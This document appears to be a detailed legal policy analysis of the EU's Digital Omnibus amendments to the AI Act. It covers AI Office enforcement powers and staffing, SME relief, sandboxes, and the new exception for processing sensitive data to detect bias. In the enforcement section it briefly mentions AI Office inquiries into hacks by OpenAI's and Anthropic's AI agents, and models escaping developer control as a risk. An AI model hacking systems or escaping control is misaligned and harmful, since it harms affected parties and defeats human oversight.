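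The 3% category is broader for the AI Office than for national authorities. Article 99(4) lists the duties it covers, and member states set the penalties for most others. Article 75c(4) lets the AI Office impose this fine for a breach of "any applicable provision", including those not on the list. For example, a supermarket that neglects its duty to support employees' AI literacy faces whatever penalty national law provides, while the American company could in theory be fined €300 million for the same breach. Parliament and the Council gave no reason for this difference.

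A company that sold a banned system should still face the 7% limit, because the paragraph containing "any applicable provision" also refers to Article 99(3), which sets that limit specifically for prohibited practices. The company might argue that its fine can't exceed 3%, since the phrase, read literally, includes the prohibitions in Article 5.

The limit on daily payments has a bigger drafting problem. For each day of delay, the company can owe up to 5% of its "average daily income or worldwide annual turnover", based on the year before. If "average daily" applies to both income and turnover, the limit is 5% of one day's average turnover (€10 billion divided by 365), or about €1.37 million a day. If it applies only to income, the limit is 5% of annual turnover, or €500 million a day, and two days' delay could cost more than the maximum fine for a prohibited practice.

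The lower figure is almost certainly right. The phrase matches Article 76 of the DSA, which has the same flaw. But Article 52, which sets the limit for national authorities, clearly refers to average daily worldwide turnover or income. The Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on large digital gatekeepers, has the same kind of limit. Patašiūtė, Prakapavičius and Tihomirova report in a legal update for the law firm Sorainen that Google faces payments of up to 5% of its worldwide daily turnover under that law. The Omnibus also requires the payments to be proportionate, and a payment of €500 million a day could hardly be proportionate.

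On the lower reading, a company that defied an order for a year would owe at most €500 million. The AI Office can use daily payments to enforce information decisions, inspections, corrective orders and commitments. It cannot impose them on providers of general-purpose models, who face only one-off fines under the Act.

### The company's rights

The AI Office must normally give a company at least ten working days to respond before taking a measure against it, as market surveillance law requires. The Office can skip this in urgent cases. Providers of general-purpose models get at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings.

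The company may also see the AI Office's file, on terms the two sides negotiate. If they can't agree, the AI Office sets the terms. The company has no right to see confidential information, internal documents or the AI Office's correspondence with national authorities. But the AI Office may disclose and use whatever it needs to prove the breach, which could include another company's secrets.

In cases about AI models, the company's outside lawyers and experts can normally read the full, unredacted file if they promise not to show it to their client. The hiring company might get similar terms, but the Omnibus doesn't guarantee them.

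The AI Office has five years to impose a penalty. The period starts on the day of the breach or, if the breach continues, on the day it ends. If the company repaired its tool in January 2029, the AI Office would have until January 2034. Once the decision is final, it has another five years to collect the money.

Under Article 75c(8), an implementing act adopted under Article 75d(3) must specify when these limitation periods are interrupted, for example by the opening of an investigation. But Article 75d(3) empowers the Commission to regulate only access to the file and the disclosure of information. Recital 33 mentions limitation periods too, so the omission is probably a mistake, but a company fined near the end of the five years would have a good reason to raise it. The Commission's July 2026 regulation doesn't solve the problem because it covers only models.

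Finally, the AI Office may use the information it collects only for the purposes of the AI Act. If officials found evidence of price-fixing in the Dublin office, they couldn't pass it on for use in a competition case.

### What an equality body can obtain

The applicant might also go to Portugal's equality body for employment, which would want to see the company's bias tests. The amended Article 77 changes how the body can get them.

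The original article, which Osborne Clarke compares with the new one, let the equality body request the documents directly and required it only to inform the market surveillance authority. The equality body must now request them through that authority, in this case the AI Office, which has to provide them "without undue delay" but has no fixed deadline.

The new route is slower when a company cooperates. A letter that used to go from Lisbon to Dublin now goes through the AI Office in Brussels, and so does the reply. The new route could also create a queue, because equality bodies and similar authorities in all 27 member states must send their requests about the biggest AI assistants to that office.

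Going through the AI Office may save time when a company resists. A small equality body has little leverage over an American company worth billions, but the AI Office can respond to a refusal with a binding decision and daily penalty payments. It may also have the documents already.

The old article covered only documentation on Annex III systems, while the new one also covers other systems and "any information". It also requires the two sides to assist each other. As under the original Act, the equality body can ask for a technical test of a high-risk system if the documents don't show whether it discriminates.

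The change probably helps with big, uncooperative providers but slows down simple requests. For those, an equality body will often do better to question the company directly, if another law allows it. Article 77 will be of limited use before December 2027, because companies don't yet have to produce most of the documents it covers.

### Can the AI Office do the work?

*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported in July 2026 that 36 people worked in the unit that evaluates advanced models. That number is often too low as a measure of the whole AI Office's capacity. A Commission official told Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, that the office had 145 staff in six teams, with 38 working on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission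 Expands Staffing*, published the same week, gives a combined total of 71 for these two units, rather than 72.

The safety unit deals with dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control, so the hiring case would probably go to the 34 people in regulation and compliance. They would have to understand and test the tool, answer the company's lawyers and defend the result in court, while also handling other companies and requests from national authorities.

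The AI Office should get 38 more staff in 2027, but according to Soares, the Commission had only proposed these posts, and they depended on the EU's 2027 budget. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) describes them as if the Commission had already secured them. Even with all 38, the Office would need to move 15 people from other work to reach the 53 posts that the Commission had estimated for central supervision.

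The Omnibus's new Article 64(3) requires the AI Office to have "adequate resources" for enforcement. It sets no figure and leaves the EU's budget procedure unchanged, so Parliament and the Council still decide the Office's funding each year. Recital 29 also calls for enough permanent staff with technical expertise, but Politis reports that the Commission has been advertising contract posts.

The AI Office may reclaim the full cost of its supervision and enforcement, including staff and technical resources, from a company in breach. If it spent €2 million on the hiring case and found a breach, it could charge the company €2 million on top of the fine. It can't reclaim costs from a company that turns out to have complied. It is doubtful that it can reclaim them after a settlement, because binding commitments don't establish a breach, and this gives companies another reason to settle.

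Fines go into the EU's general budget, so large fines won't pay for more investigators. The Omnibus doesn't specify whether reclaimed costs return to the AI Office.

Article 75a(7) allows the AI Office to appoint independent experts and auditors, as well as investigators from national authorities if those authorities agree. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts also supports its work, although Politis reports that the panel first met only in the summer of 2026.

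Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk, told Soares that only about 35 people work on enforcement and that they should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. That makes sense if the main worry is a model that helps people build weapons or escapes its developer's control. But it would leave fewer people for cases like the hiring tool, which national authorities can't take over because only the AI Office has authority over them.

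A contested case under the DSA can take more than two years. The Commission opened proceedings against the online marketplace AliExpress in March 2024 and fined it €550 million in July 2026. At that pace, a hiring case opened in late 2028 would end in early 2031, after the tool had ranked many more applicants.

The AI Office will therefore have a strong incentive to settle. For models, it already treats technical talks with providers as its "first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for cases where talks aren't enough, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. With its present staff, it can probably handle a few large cases at a time, but it can't routinely check every system it supervises. Settlements will work only if companies believe the Office could win a long case.

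### No public case so far

By 6 December 2026, no case under Articles 75a to 75d had become public. The AI Office's best-known inquiries, into the hacks by OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI agents, appear to rest on the separate rules for general-purpose models. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

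The AI Office may have opened a case about an AI system without announcing it. The Office also has little to enforce yet, because until December 2027 a case can concern the prohibitions, the transparency duties or AI literacy, but not the high-risk rules that the hiring company broke. The ban on AI-made intimate imagery, which could well lead to the first case, had applied for only four days.

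## Lighter duties for companies

The Omnibus strengthens enforcement against the largest AI companies but lightens several duties, mostly for smaller ones. The Commission wanted to remove the duties on AI literacy and on registering systems that their providers consider harmless, but Parliament and the Council kept both in a weaker form. They also tightened the duty to help other companies that turn an existing product into a high-risk system.

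### AI literacy

The original Article 4 required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", sufficient AI literacy among their staff and among contractors and others who operated AI on their behalf. It applied to companies of any size, so a bakery whose manager wrote adverts with a chatbot had to comply.

The European Commission proposed to replace this with a duty on itself and the member states to "encourage" companies to train their staff. It argued that one rule couldn't suit every company and that the burden fell hardest on small ones. The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Proposal to amend the AI Act (Digital Omnibus on AI)* says the change was also meant to avoid overlap with the rules on the competence of people who operate high-risk systems. Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus changes to the AI Act* calls the change one of the most controversial in the proposal.

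Parliament and the Council, which had added the literacy duty to the original Act, kept it. Companies must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. The Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply, and the AI Board must recommend common objectives.

The legal difference is smaller than it looks, because the old rule required companies to ensure AI literacy only "to their best extent", which was already less than a guarantee. Suppose the supermarket chain gives its recruiters an hour's training on how the ranking tool works and where it goes wrong. Under the old rule, an authority could have asked whether an hour was enough to make them sufficiently literate. Under the new rule, the chain has a good argument that it has done its duty, even if one recruiter still treats the ranking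 as final. If it offers no training or guidance at all, it breaks both rules.

Article 26 separately requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence and training. That duty starts in December 2027 for hiring tools, and the Omnibus didn't weaken it. The weaker literacy rule therefore matters most for everyday AI, such as the bakery's chatbot.

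According to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which accompanied the proposal, lifting the duty would have saved up to €222.75 million a year, more than half of the total savings the Commission expected. The Commission assumed that about 222,750 companies with ten or more employees use AI, and that the duty costs each of them up to €1,000 a year on top of what they would spend on training anyway.

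The Commission's €1,000 figure is a guess. In a survey of companies that had signed the AI Pact, a voluntary scheme for preparing for the Act, 36% put the extra cost at between zero and €10,000 a year. The Commission chose a figure near the bottom of that range because large companies were overrepresented in the survey. The Omnibus keeps a duty on companies, so they can save only part of the estimated amount.

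### Registering systems judged harmless

Under the original Act, a provider that used the filter for its Annex III system, such as an interview scheduler, had to document its reasons and register the system in the EU database. The Commission proposed to keep the documentation requirement but drop the registration.

The Omnibus keeps both but deletes two of the nine items in the database entry: a short summary of the provider's reasons and the list of member states where the system is available. The provider must still describe the system's purpose and name the exception it relies on.

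The European Commission estimated that registration takes two and a half hours and costs €100. It expected at most 1,485 companies to need it, so abolishing the duty would have saved up to €148,500 a year across the EU. Even if ten times as many companies had to register, the cost would be small compared with the benefit. Authorities can ask for a provider's assessment, but without the database they might not know that the system exists.

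The two deletions save even less, and they make the entry less useful. The provider has to write down its reasons anyway, so summarising them would take minutes. Without the summary, a jobseeker or journalist can see that a provider relies on the exception for narrow procedural tasks, but not why. Without the list of countries, the Portuguese authority can't tell from the entry whether anyone sells the system in Portugal.

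### Relief by company size

The Omnibus adopts the Commission's existing definitions of company size. An SME has fewer than 250 employees and either a turnover of up to €50 million or a balance sheet total of up to €43 million. An SMC exceeds the SME limits but has fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of up to €150 million, according to Cuatrecasas, or a balance sheet total of up to €129 million. These figures normally include a parent company's staff and turnover, so a 40-person subsidiary of a car maker isn't an SME.

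| Relief | Original Act | Commission's proposal | Omnibus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short form for technical documentation | SMEs | SMEs and SMCs | SMEs and SMCs |
| Simplified quality management | Microenterprises (fewer than 10 employees) | All SMEs | SMEs without partner or linked companies |
| Lower limits on fines | SMEs | SMEs and SMCs | SMEs for all fines, SMCs for all except those for prohibited practices |

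In recital 6, the EU explains that SMCs face similar administrative problems to SMEs, and that a company shouldn't suddenly face the rules for large enterprises as it grows. Parliament amended the Commission's draft of this recital to add that the relief must safeguard the Act's objectives and level of protection.

The short form must still cover every element that Annex IV of the Act requires, such as how the system works and how the provider tested it. Its main legal advantage is that notified bodies must accept it. A provider of hiring tools assesses its own product, so its only benefit is the shorter paperwork.

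Simplified quality management could be worth more. Article 17 requires a provider to have written procedures for matters such as design, testing, data management and incident reporting, and a small company may have to write most of them from scratch. The European Commission estimated that about 7,000 more companies would benefit, but it had no reliable basis for estimating how much they would save.

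A company can't use the simplified route if it has a "partner" or "linked" enterprise. Another company with a stake of 25% or more usually counts as a partner, with exceptions for some investors, such as venture capital funds. A start-up could therefore lose access to the simplified route by selling a quarter of its shares to an industrial group, even if it remains an SME.

The Omnibus also amends Article 17 to require quality management to be proportionate to a provider's size, "in particular" if the provider is an SME or SMC. This changes little because the original article already required proportionality for providers of every size.

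### Sandboxes and tests in the real world

An AI regulatory sandbox lets a company develop and test a system under supervision before selling it, following a plan agreed with an authority. If the company follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, authorities can't fine it for breaking the AI Act during the test, but it remains liable for any damage it causes.

The Omnibus moves the deadline for each member state to have at least one sandbox running from 2 August 2026 to 2 August 2027. The European Commission promised "a broader use" of sandboxes and didn't list this delay among its main changes. Companies must wait longer for help, but the sandboxes are now due four months before the rules for Annex III systems start, rather than on the same day. That is still little time to test a hiring tool, correct it and complete the conformity assessment.

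The AI Office may also run an EU-level sandbox, with priority for SMEs and SMCs. The Commission planned to open one from 2028 with three staff, but the Omnibus neither requires this nor sets a date. Only systems under the AI Office's supervision are eligible, which limits the value of the priority because few small companies train their own general-purpose model or have a product inside a very large platform. A small firm whose hiring tool runs on another company's model would normally have to use a national sandbox.

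EU data protection bodies wanted national data protection authorities to be directly involved in supervising personal data in the EU-level sandbox, according to Taylor Wessing. The Omnibus partly meets this request by requiring the AI Office to cooperate closely with the authorities responsible for other EU laws.

Companies can also test high-risk systems on real people outside a sandbox. The original Article 60 allowed this for Annex III systems, with safeguards such as a testing plan and, normally, informed consent. The Commission proposed extending this to regulated products, and the Omnibus does so for those in Section A. A lift maker can now test its AI door system in an occupied building before putting it on the market. A medical device company can also test its systems this way, but must still follow the rules on clinical studies.

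For Section B products, such as cars, the new Article 60a lets each member state decide whether to allow tests. The Commission had proposed voluntary agreements between itself and the member states. A state that allows tests must adopt a framework, alone or with others, and notify the Commission before using it. The framework must include most of Article 60's safeguards, but it can omit the condition that people can reverse or disregard the system's decisions, perhaps because nobody can reverse an emergency stop.

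The Commission expected the car industry to be among the main beneficiaries. The Omnibus limited where machine makers can use the AI Act's testing route by moving machinery from Section A to Section B. The manufacturer of the robot arm can use the route only in countries that adopt a framework, whereas under Section A it could have relied on Article 60 throughout the EU.

### Reusing data protection assessments

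Parliament and the Council added another simplification that wasn't in the Commission's proposal. Many deployers that must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27 also need a data protection impact assessment under the GDPR. Under the original Act, the rights assessment had to "complement" the data protection assessment where the two overlapped. The amended article clarifies that the deployer may refer to or copy the relevant parts of the data protection assessment.

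This mainly helps public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and banks and insurers that use AI for certain decisions about individuals. A city council, unlike a private supermarket, needs a rights assessment for its hiring tool. The council could copy the description of the applicants' data and the risks to applicants from its earlier document. If that document didn't explain who will oversee the tool and how applicants can complain, the council would have to add that.

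The AI Office must provide a questionnaire with room for such references, including through an automated tool. This should reduce the amount of writing, but the council still has to consider the same risks.

### Helping a company that changes the system

The change to Article 25, also absent from the Commission's proposal, increases companies' duties. Suppose a firm sells an assistant that sorts office documents by relevance, and a recruitment agency adapts it to rank CVs. The agency becomes the provider of a high-risk system and must prove that the system meets the requirements, although it didn't build the original.

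The original Act already required the first firm to cooperate and hand over the necessary information. The amended text on EUR-Lex specifies what this includes, where relevant:

- technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance
- information about the system's known limitations and the ways it fails
- targeted technical access, including for testing

The Omnibus also introduces fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover for refusing. This helps the agency, which no longer has to rely on the firm's goodwill. It also helps the applicants if the agency learns about a weakness it would otherwise have missed.

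The firm can avoid the stricter duty by clearly specifying that customers may not turn its assistant into a high-risk system. The original Act had the same exception. This takes one sentence in the terms of use, so most sellers of general office software have good reason to include it. The stricter duty will mainly affect firms that want customers in fields such as recruitment, and firms that forget to rule out high-risk uses.

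The exception doesn't apply to a product that is already high-risk, because nobody can turn it "into" a high-risk system. In Schnurr's example, a retailer extends its hiring tool to promotions and so probably becomes the provider. The tool's original maker would have to help the retailer, regardless of the maker's terms of use.

A related rule requires a provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing what information and help the suppliers will give. The Omnibus expressly includes suppliers of AI models and attaches the same fines. The exemption for open-source tools doesn't cover general-purpose models. Read literally, the rule would require the developer of a freely downloadable language model to have a written agreement with every company that builds a high-risk system on it, which is hard to imagine in practice.

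### The same hiring tool from two firms

Suppose two independent firms launch identical CV-ranking tools in January 2028, after the high-risk rules have started. One has 40 employees and a turnover of €6 million, so it is an SME. The other has 600 employees and a turnover of €90 million, so it is an SMC. Both build on another company's language model.

| | 40-person firm | 600-person firm |
|---|---|---|
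| AI literacy | Softer duty | Softer duty |
| Technical documentation | Short form, as before | Short form, newly available |
| Quality management | Simplified in part, newly available | Full system in proportion to its size, as before |
| Maximum fine for breaking the high-risk rules | €180,000, as before | €2.7 million, down from €15 million |
| Maximum fine for misleading an authority | €60,000, as before | €900,000, down from €7.5 million |
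| Maximum fine for a prohibited practice | €420,000, as before | €35 million, as before |
| National sandbox | Priority and normally free access, as before | No right to either |
| Helping a customer that becomes the provider | More detailed duty, now with fines | More detailed duty, now with fines |

Both firms must still meet all the requirements for high-risk systems and complete a conformity assessment. This is right for applicants, because the smaller firm might sell its tool to a national supermarket chain, where it could rank far more people than the larger competitor's tool does. Lawmakers could simplify how small firms prove that a tool is safe, but they couldn't relax the safety requirements by company size without giving some applicants less protection than others. This limits how much companies can save through any relief based on size.

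The European Commission estimated that the short form would save the 600-person firm about €2,000 per high-risk system, or roughly 0.002% of its turnover. It expected 1,250 SMCs to save a total of €2.5 million a year, but its own assumptions give about 520 companies and a saving of about €1 million. It assumed that the EU has 38,000 SMCs, that 41% use AI, that a third of those also develop it and that the Act's requirements affect a tenth of the developers.

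Eunews (2025) gave a much larger figure, reporting that the relief for SMEs and SMCs would save at least €225 million a year. That is almost exactly the sum of the Commission's estimates for SMC documentation and AI literacy, and literacy accounts for 99% of that sum.

The lower maximum fines are worth more to the larger firm than the short form, at least to its insurers and investors. They also mean that the maximum rises less when a company grows. Under the original Act, if a company with a turnover of €40 million hired enough people to stop being an SME, its maximum fine for breaking the high-risk rules rose from €1.2 million to €15 million. Now the jump comes when a company outgrows the SMC limits, and at a turnover of €150 million the maximum rises from €4.5 million to €15 million. For prohibited practices, the maximum still jumps when a company stops being an SME. But a company that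 follows the rules saves nothing from a lower maximum, and authorities already had to keep fines proportionate.

The 40-person firm gets only one new benefit that larger companies don't, simplified quality management. This could be valuable, since the cost of writing procedures doesn't fall in proportion to the number of employees. However, the firm can't know which elements it may simplify until the Commission issues guidelines, and the Omnibus sets no deadline for them. A cautious firm might therefore follow the full standard, EN 18286, which gives a presumption of conformity.

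The delay is worth far more than the relief for smaller companies. The European Commission estimated that waiting for standards would save companies €68 million to €204 million a year. Either firm could also save more by launching the tool in November 2027, in time for the grandfathering clause to apply.

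## Using sensitive personal data to find bias

A lender usually has to know which applicants belong to an ethnic minority to find out whether its scoring model disadvantages that minority. The GDPR prohibits processing data on ethnic origin and other "special categories" unless an exception applies. The other categories are political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, health, sex life, sexual orientation, genetic data and biometric data used to identify someone. The AI Act's definitions, as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, use the same categories. Sex and age are not among them, so the lender can check for bias against women or older people under the GDPR's ordinary rules.

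One of the GDPR's exceptions is explicit consent, but consent must be freely given, and someone who needs a loan may not feel free to refuse. The original AI Act therefore added its own exception in Article 10(5), which allowed providers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data where this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. It didn't cover providers of other systems or any deployers. The Omnibus deleted the paragraph before it started to apply.

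Paragraph 1 of its replacement, Article 4a, keeps the exception for providers of high-risk systems. Paragraph 2 extends it to deployers of those systems, and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models.

The European Parliament and the Council of the EU justify the extension in recital 9 by pointing out that deployers can also cause bias, and that bias also occurs in systems that aren't high-risk. A supermarket could introduce bias into a sound hiring tool by feeding it a one-sided record of past hires. Software that detects financial fraud is exempt from the high-risk category for credit scoring, but it can still wrongly block customers from one minority more often than other customers.

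Paragraph 2 permits these checks but does not require them. Article 10 will require providers of high-risk systems to look for bias once the high-risk rules start, and they can already use the exception to prepare. Recital 9 ties the exception's start to the date when the AI Act began to apply, so it has been available since 2 August 2026 at the latest. If Parliament and the Council had left the exception among the high-risk requirements, it would have been delayed with them.

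### The six conditions

Anyone who relies on Article 4a must comply with the GDPR and also meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective for finding and correcting the bias.
- Technical limits restrict reuse of the data, and state-of-the-art measures protect them, including pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes, for example).
- Only authorised people with a duty of confidentiality have access, and the organisation controls and documents that access.
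- No other party receives the data or gets access to them.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it strictly needed the data and why other data would not have been enough.

The ban on sharing has the largest practical effect, and it is a good reason for the new article to include deployers. The software company that makes the hiring tool never meets the applicants, and the supermarket may not send it data on their ethnicity. The new article lets the supermarket, as a deployer, run the test itself and tell the software company only the overall results, such as the share of each group that reached the shortlist.

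The same condition could hinder independent audits. The Omnibus doesn't define "other parties", so it is unclear whether the term includes an outside statistician or cloud company working for the lender. If it does, a small firm with no statistician of its own could hardly use the exception.

### "Necessary" or "strictly necessary"

The European Commission proposed a lower threshold than the one in the original Act. Parliament and the Council raised it again in stages.

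| Version | Providers of high-risk systems | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Original AI Act | Strictly necessary | No exception |
| Commission's proposal, November 2025 | Necessary | Necessary and proportionate |
| Parliament's committee report, March 2026 | Strictly necessary | Necessary |
| Omnibus | Strictly necessary | Strictly necessary |

The Omnibus defines neither term. In EU data protection law, "necessary" already means more than useful. Where the word "strictly" is added, a court should interpret the exception narrowly and ask whether the organisation could have used data on fewer people, fewer traits or a shorter period. The practical difference is smaller than the long argument over the word suggests, because the Commission's version also allowed sensitive data only where no other data would be effective. The stricter test probably matters most once a lender has shown that it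 needs real data and must decide how much to collect.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) gave their views on 20 January 2026. In the EDPB and EDPS's *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), they supported the extension in principle. They accepted that undetected bias may put more people at risk than the test does, and that a list of high-risk systems can never include every system that harms people. But they wanted strict necessity for everyone who uses the exception. They also asked lawmakers to

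- limit the exception for other systems to cases where the possible harm from bias is serious enough to justify using sensitive data,
- give examples of such systems in a recital, and
- clarify whether the new article created a duty to check for bias or only a permission.

The Council acted first, restoring strict necessity in its draft of February 2026. The draft added that systems outside the high-risk category would probably need the exception less often, because they pose lower risks. In comments published by the Council of the European Union, Ireland objected that this gave no guidance on what would count as exceptional, and asked how such a system could meet the strict test. Poland wanted clearer limits and more privacy safeguards. The Council kept strict necessity in its negotiating position of 13 March (Niestadt, 2026, *Parliament's emerging position on the Digital Omnibus on AI*).

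Parliament's negotiators debated the strict necessity test and, in a draft of 11 March, removed the word "strict" for systems that aren't high-risk, according to Stieffatre's *MEPs finalise their negotiations on report revising AI Act*. In the European Parliament's *Report on the proposal for a regulation* (2026), the article required only necessity for these systems, but the recital explaining it referred to strict necessity. The political deal in May applied the strict test to both high-risk and other systems, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*.

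The data protection bodies therefore got the word they wanted and a clear statement that paragraph 2 creates no duty. They got less on the other two points. Paragraph 2 covers only biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, but it doesn't require the harm to be serious. Recital 9 gives one example, software that scores applications for public permits or licences, which is little help to a private company deciding whether its own case is exceptional.

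### A lender tests its scoring model

Suppose a lender has built its own model to score loan applicants. Members of an ethnic minority, who make up 5% of applicants, complain that it rejects them too often. The model doesn't use ethnicity, but it uses postcodes and the time someone has lived at an address, and both may differ between ethnic groups.

Credit scoring is on the Annex III list, so from December 2027 the lender will have a duty to examine its data for bias. Testing the model now is voluntary, but the lender can rely on paragraph 1 because recital 9 expressly allows providers to prepare. Even if a court decided that the model isn't legally high-risk yet, paragraph 2 would cover it under the same six conditions.

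The lender has to consider less intrusive methods before it asks anyone about their ethnicity. It could use anonymous census figures to compare approval rates between districts with many members of the minority and districts with few. This is cheap, but it can't show whether the lender treats members of the minority differently from their neighbours.

The lender could also create pairs of synthetic applicants with the same income and debts but different postcodes. If the model gives one applicant in each pair a much lower score, the lender has found a possible cause. It still doesn't know how many real people are affected. A realistic synthetic population would help, but to create one, the lender would need real people's data to learn how the minority's finances and addresses differ from everyone else's.

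A third option is a proxy, such as guessing ethnicity from surnames. Suppose the model really approves 70% of majority applicants and 50% of minority applicants, a gap of 20 percentage points. Suppose also that 60% of the people with a "minority" surname belong to the minority, compared with 2% of everyone else, and that surnames make no other difference to approval. The lender would then see these approval rates:

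- "minority" surnames: 0.60 × 50% + 0.40 × 70% = 58%
- other surnames: 0.02 × 50% + 0.98 × 70% = 69.6%

The gap appears to be 11.6 points instead of 20 because wrong guesses mix the two groups. A small real gap could disappear. The proxy also may not avoid the legal problem, because the GDPR's prohibition covers data "revealing" ethnic origin. A list of customers the lender has labelled as probable members of a minority could well count.

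If one of these methods is enough to find and fix the problem, the lender may not go on to use sensitive data. For example, if the synthetic pairs show that the model penalises certain postcodes for no good reason, the lender can correct that first and check whether the district figures improve. If the results remain unclear, it records what it tried and why that wasn't enough, and this record forms the core of the written reasons that the sixth condition requires.

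**Collecting real data.** The lender could ask a random sample of applicants about their ethnicity after deciding on their loans, so that nobody fears the answer will count against them. Article 4a lifts the GDPR's prohibition but doesn't oblige anyone to reply. If people who distrust the lender are less likely to answer, the sample will be distorted.

Strict necessity is difficult to apply to sample size. If everyone answered, 2,000 applicants would include about 100 members of the minority, enough to detect a gap of 20 points almost every time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of five points, the lender would need about 15,000 applicants. Detecting subtler discrimination therefore requires sensitive data from more people, and the Omnibus gives no guidance on how much data collection is justified to find a bias of a given size.

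The lender stores the answers under code numbers, where the scoring system and the marketing department can't read them. Two or three named analysts have access. They compare approval rates, but a gap alone doesn't prove that the model is biased, because the groups may differ in income or debt. A better test is whether borrowers with the same score repay equally well. If minority borrowers default less often than others with the same score, the model overstates their risk. A sample of 2,000 is too small for this comparison, because only about 50 members of the minority would have received a loan.

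Suppose the analysts find that the model gives too much weight to the time spent at one address. The lender retrains the model, repeats the test on the same sample and deletes the answers once the gap has closed. It can keep overall figures that identify nobody. If the lender retrains the model a year later and wants to repeat the test, it may have to ask people again.

If the test finds no bias, there is nothing to correct, so only the retention period limits how long the lender can keep the answers. The lender sets that period itself, but the GDPR forbids keeping personal data longer than its purpose requires.

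### A necessary check or a wider opening

The argument for Article 4a is that people can't correct discrimination they can't see. Removing ethnicity from a model's inputs doesn't remove its effects, as the lender's use of addresses shows, and without data on ethnicity the lender can't tell whether its model is fair. The same is true of disability, which involves health data. The European Disability Forum's *EDF Briefing on the AI Omnibus* (2026) warns that biased AI can harm people with disabilities. A hiring tool that marks down gaps in a CV could exclude people who were ill for a year, and an employer without data on applicants' health wouldn't notice.

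However, permission to use sensitive data helps only companies that want to look for bias. A lender that finds bias creates evidence that a rejected applicant might use in court, or that an equality body might obtain through the supervising authority. If a company has no duty to test for bias, a cautious lawyer may advise against it.

European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups that opposes the change, accepts that detecting bias matters, but argues in *AI Omnibus deal* that this need shouldn't make highly sensitive data a normal part of AI development. It also fears that the companion proposal on data law will add further exceptions.

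Four of the six conditions address much of this concern. The limits on reuse, access and sharing bar the lender from selling its list of minority customers or using it for advertising, and the deletion requirement limits how long the list could be stolen. A lender that ignores a condition loses the exception and may be processing the data illegally under the GDPR, which allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover. The EDPB and EDPS consider data protection authorities primarily responsible for supervising this processing. Those authorities already exist in every member state, unlike some of those the AI Act requires.

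The other two conditions are weaker because they depend on the company's judgement. The lender decides whether synthetic data would have been enough and writes down its reasons. It doesn't need anyone's approval beforehand, and an authority might not read those reasons until after a complaint or a leak. The conditions also don't limit how many organisations can collect such data. Thousands of lenders, employers and software companies could each hold a small, well-protected file on people's ethnicity or health, and some of those files would leak.

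The exception gives the most latitude to developers of AI models. A flaw in a large language model can affect every product built on it, so its developer has a strong argument for testing it on many traits and in many languages. Because no such model is ever completely free of bias, the developer could claim that correction is never finished, leaving the retention period as the only deadline for deleting the data. The conditions work well for the lender, whose test of a single scoring model has a beginning and an end, but they could allow the developer of a general-purpose model to keep sensitive data almost permanently unless authorities require a separate justification and a separate deadline for each test. In January, the EDPB and the Commission were preparing joint guidelines on how the GDPR and the AI Act fit together, which would be a sensible place for this requirement.

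## What industry, rights groups and scholars say

Most of the organisations that commented on the Omnibus after the deal of 7 May 2026 were dissatisfied, but for opposite reasons. In a joint paper, *The AI Omnibus* (2026), the digital rights network EDRi and eight other groups, including Access Now and Amnesty International, called on Parliament to reject the Omnibus, objecting that it weakened the AI Act before its main safeguards had started to apply. CCIA Europe, which represents large technology companies, complained that so much effort had produced "so few results". Both criticisms could be right, because a law can reduce protection without making compliance much easier.

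### Was the delay unavoidable?

CCIA Europe called the postponement of the high-risk rules "the bare minimum" because the technical standards "necessary for compliance" were still missing. But companies can comply without those missing standards, as Caroli pointed out in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, which discusses the Commission's proposal. Caroli considers the member states' delays even more important than the late standards, because the Act does need national authorities to enforce it.

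The delay is harder to justify from a company's point of view, because the maker of a hiring tool can test it for bias even if its country hasn't named a regulator.

EDRi argues that the EU should have dealt with the problem through timely guidance, properly funded authorities and usable compliance tools. That was a realistic alternative in early 2025, but not in June 2026, when EDRi asked Parliament to vote the law down. Had Parliament done so, the rules for Annex III systems would have started less than seven weeks later, too soon for anyone to write the missing standards. By the summer of 2026 some delay was hard to avoid, mainly because the standards bodies, the member states and the Commission had all missed earlier deadlines, but the length of the delay was still a political choice.

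CCIA Europe also wanted a 12-month grace period for marking and labelling AI-generated content. Without it, the association said, developers and deployers would have "almost no time" to comply by 2 August. That was true of deployers, but not of developers whose generators were already on the market. The consumer organisation BEUC, by contrast, welcomed the shorter deadline in *AI Omnibus risks creating dangerous regulatory loopholes and weakening consumer protection* (2026). The Commission had proposed a grace period until February 2027.

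### Sixteen more months without the high-risk rules

Companies that use AI in hiring, credit scoring or insurance won't have to prove until December 2027 that their systems are safe, according to BEUC's *EU adopts the AI Omnibus* (2026). EDRi also names policing, migration, education and the justice system as sensitive areas. It puts the delay at 15 months, but the period from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 is 16 months.

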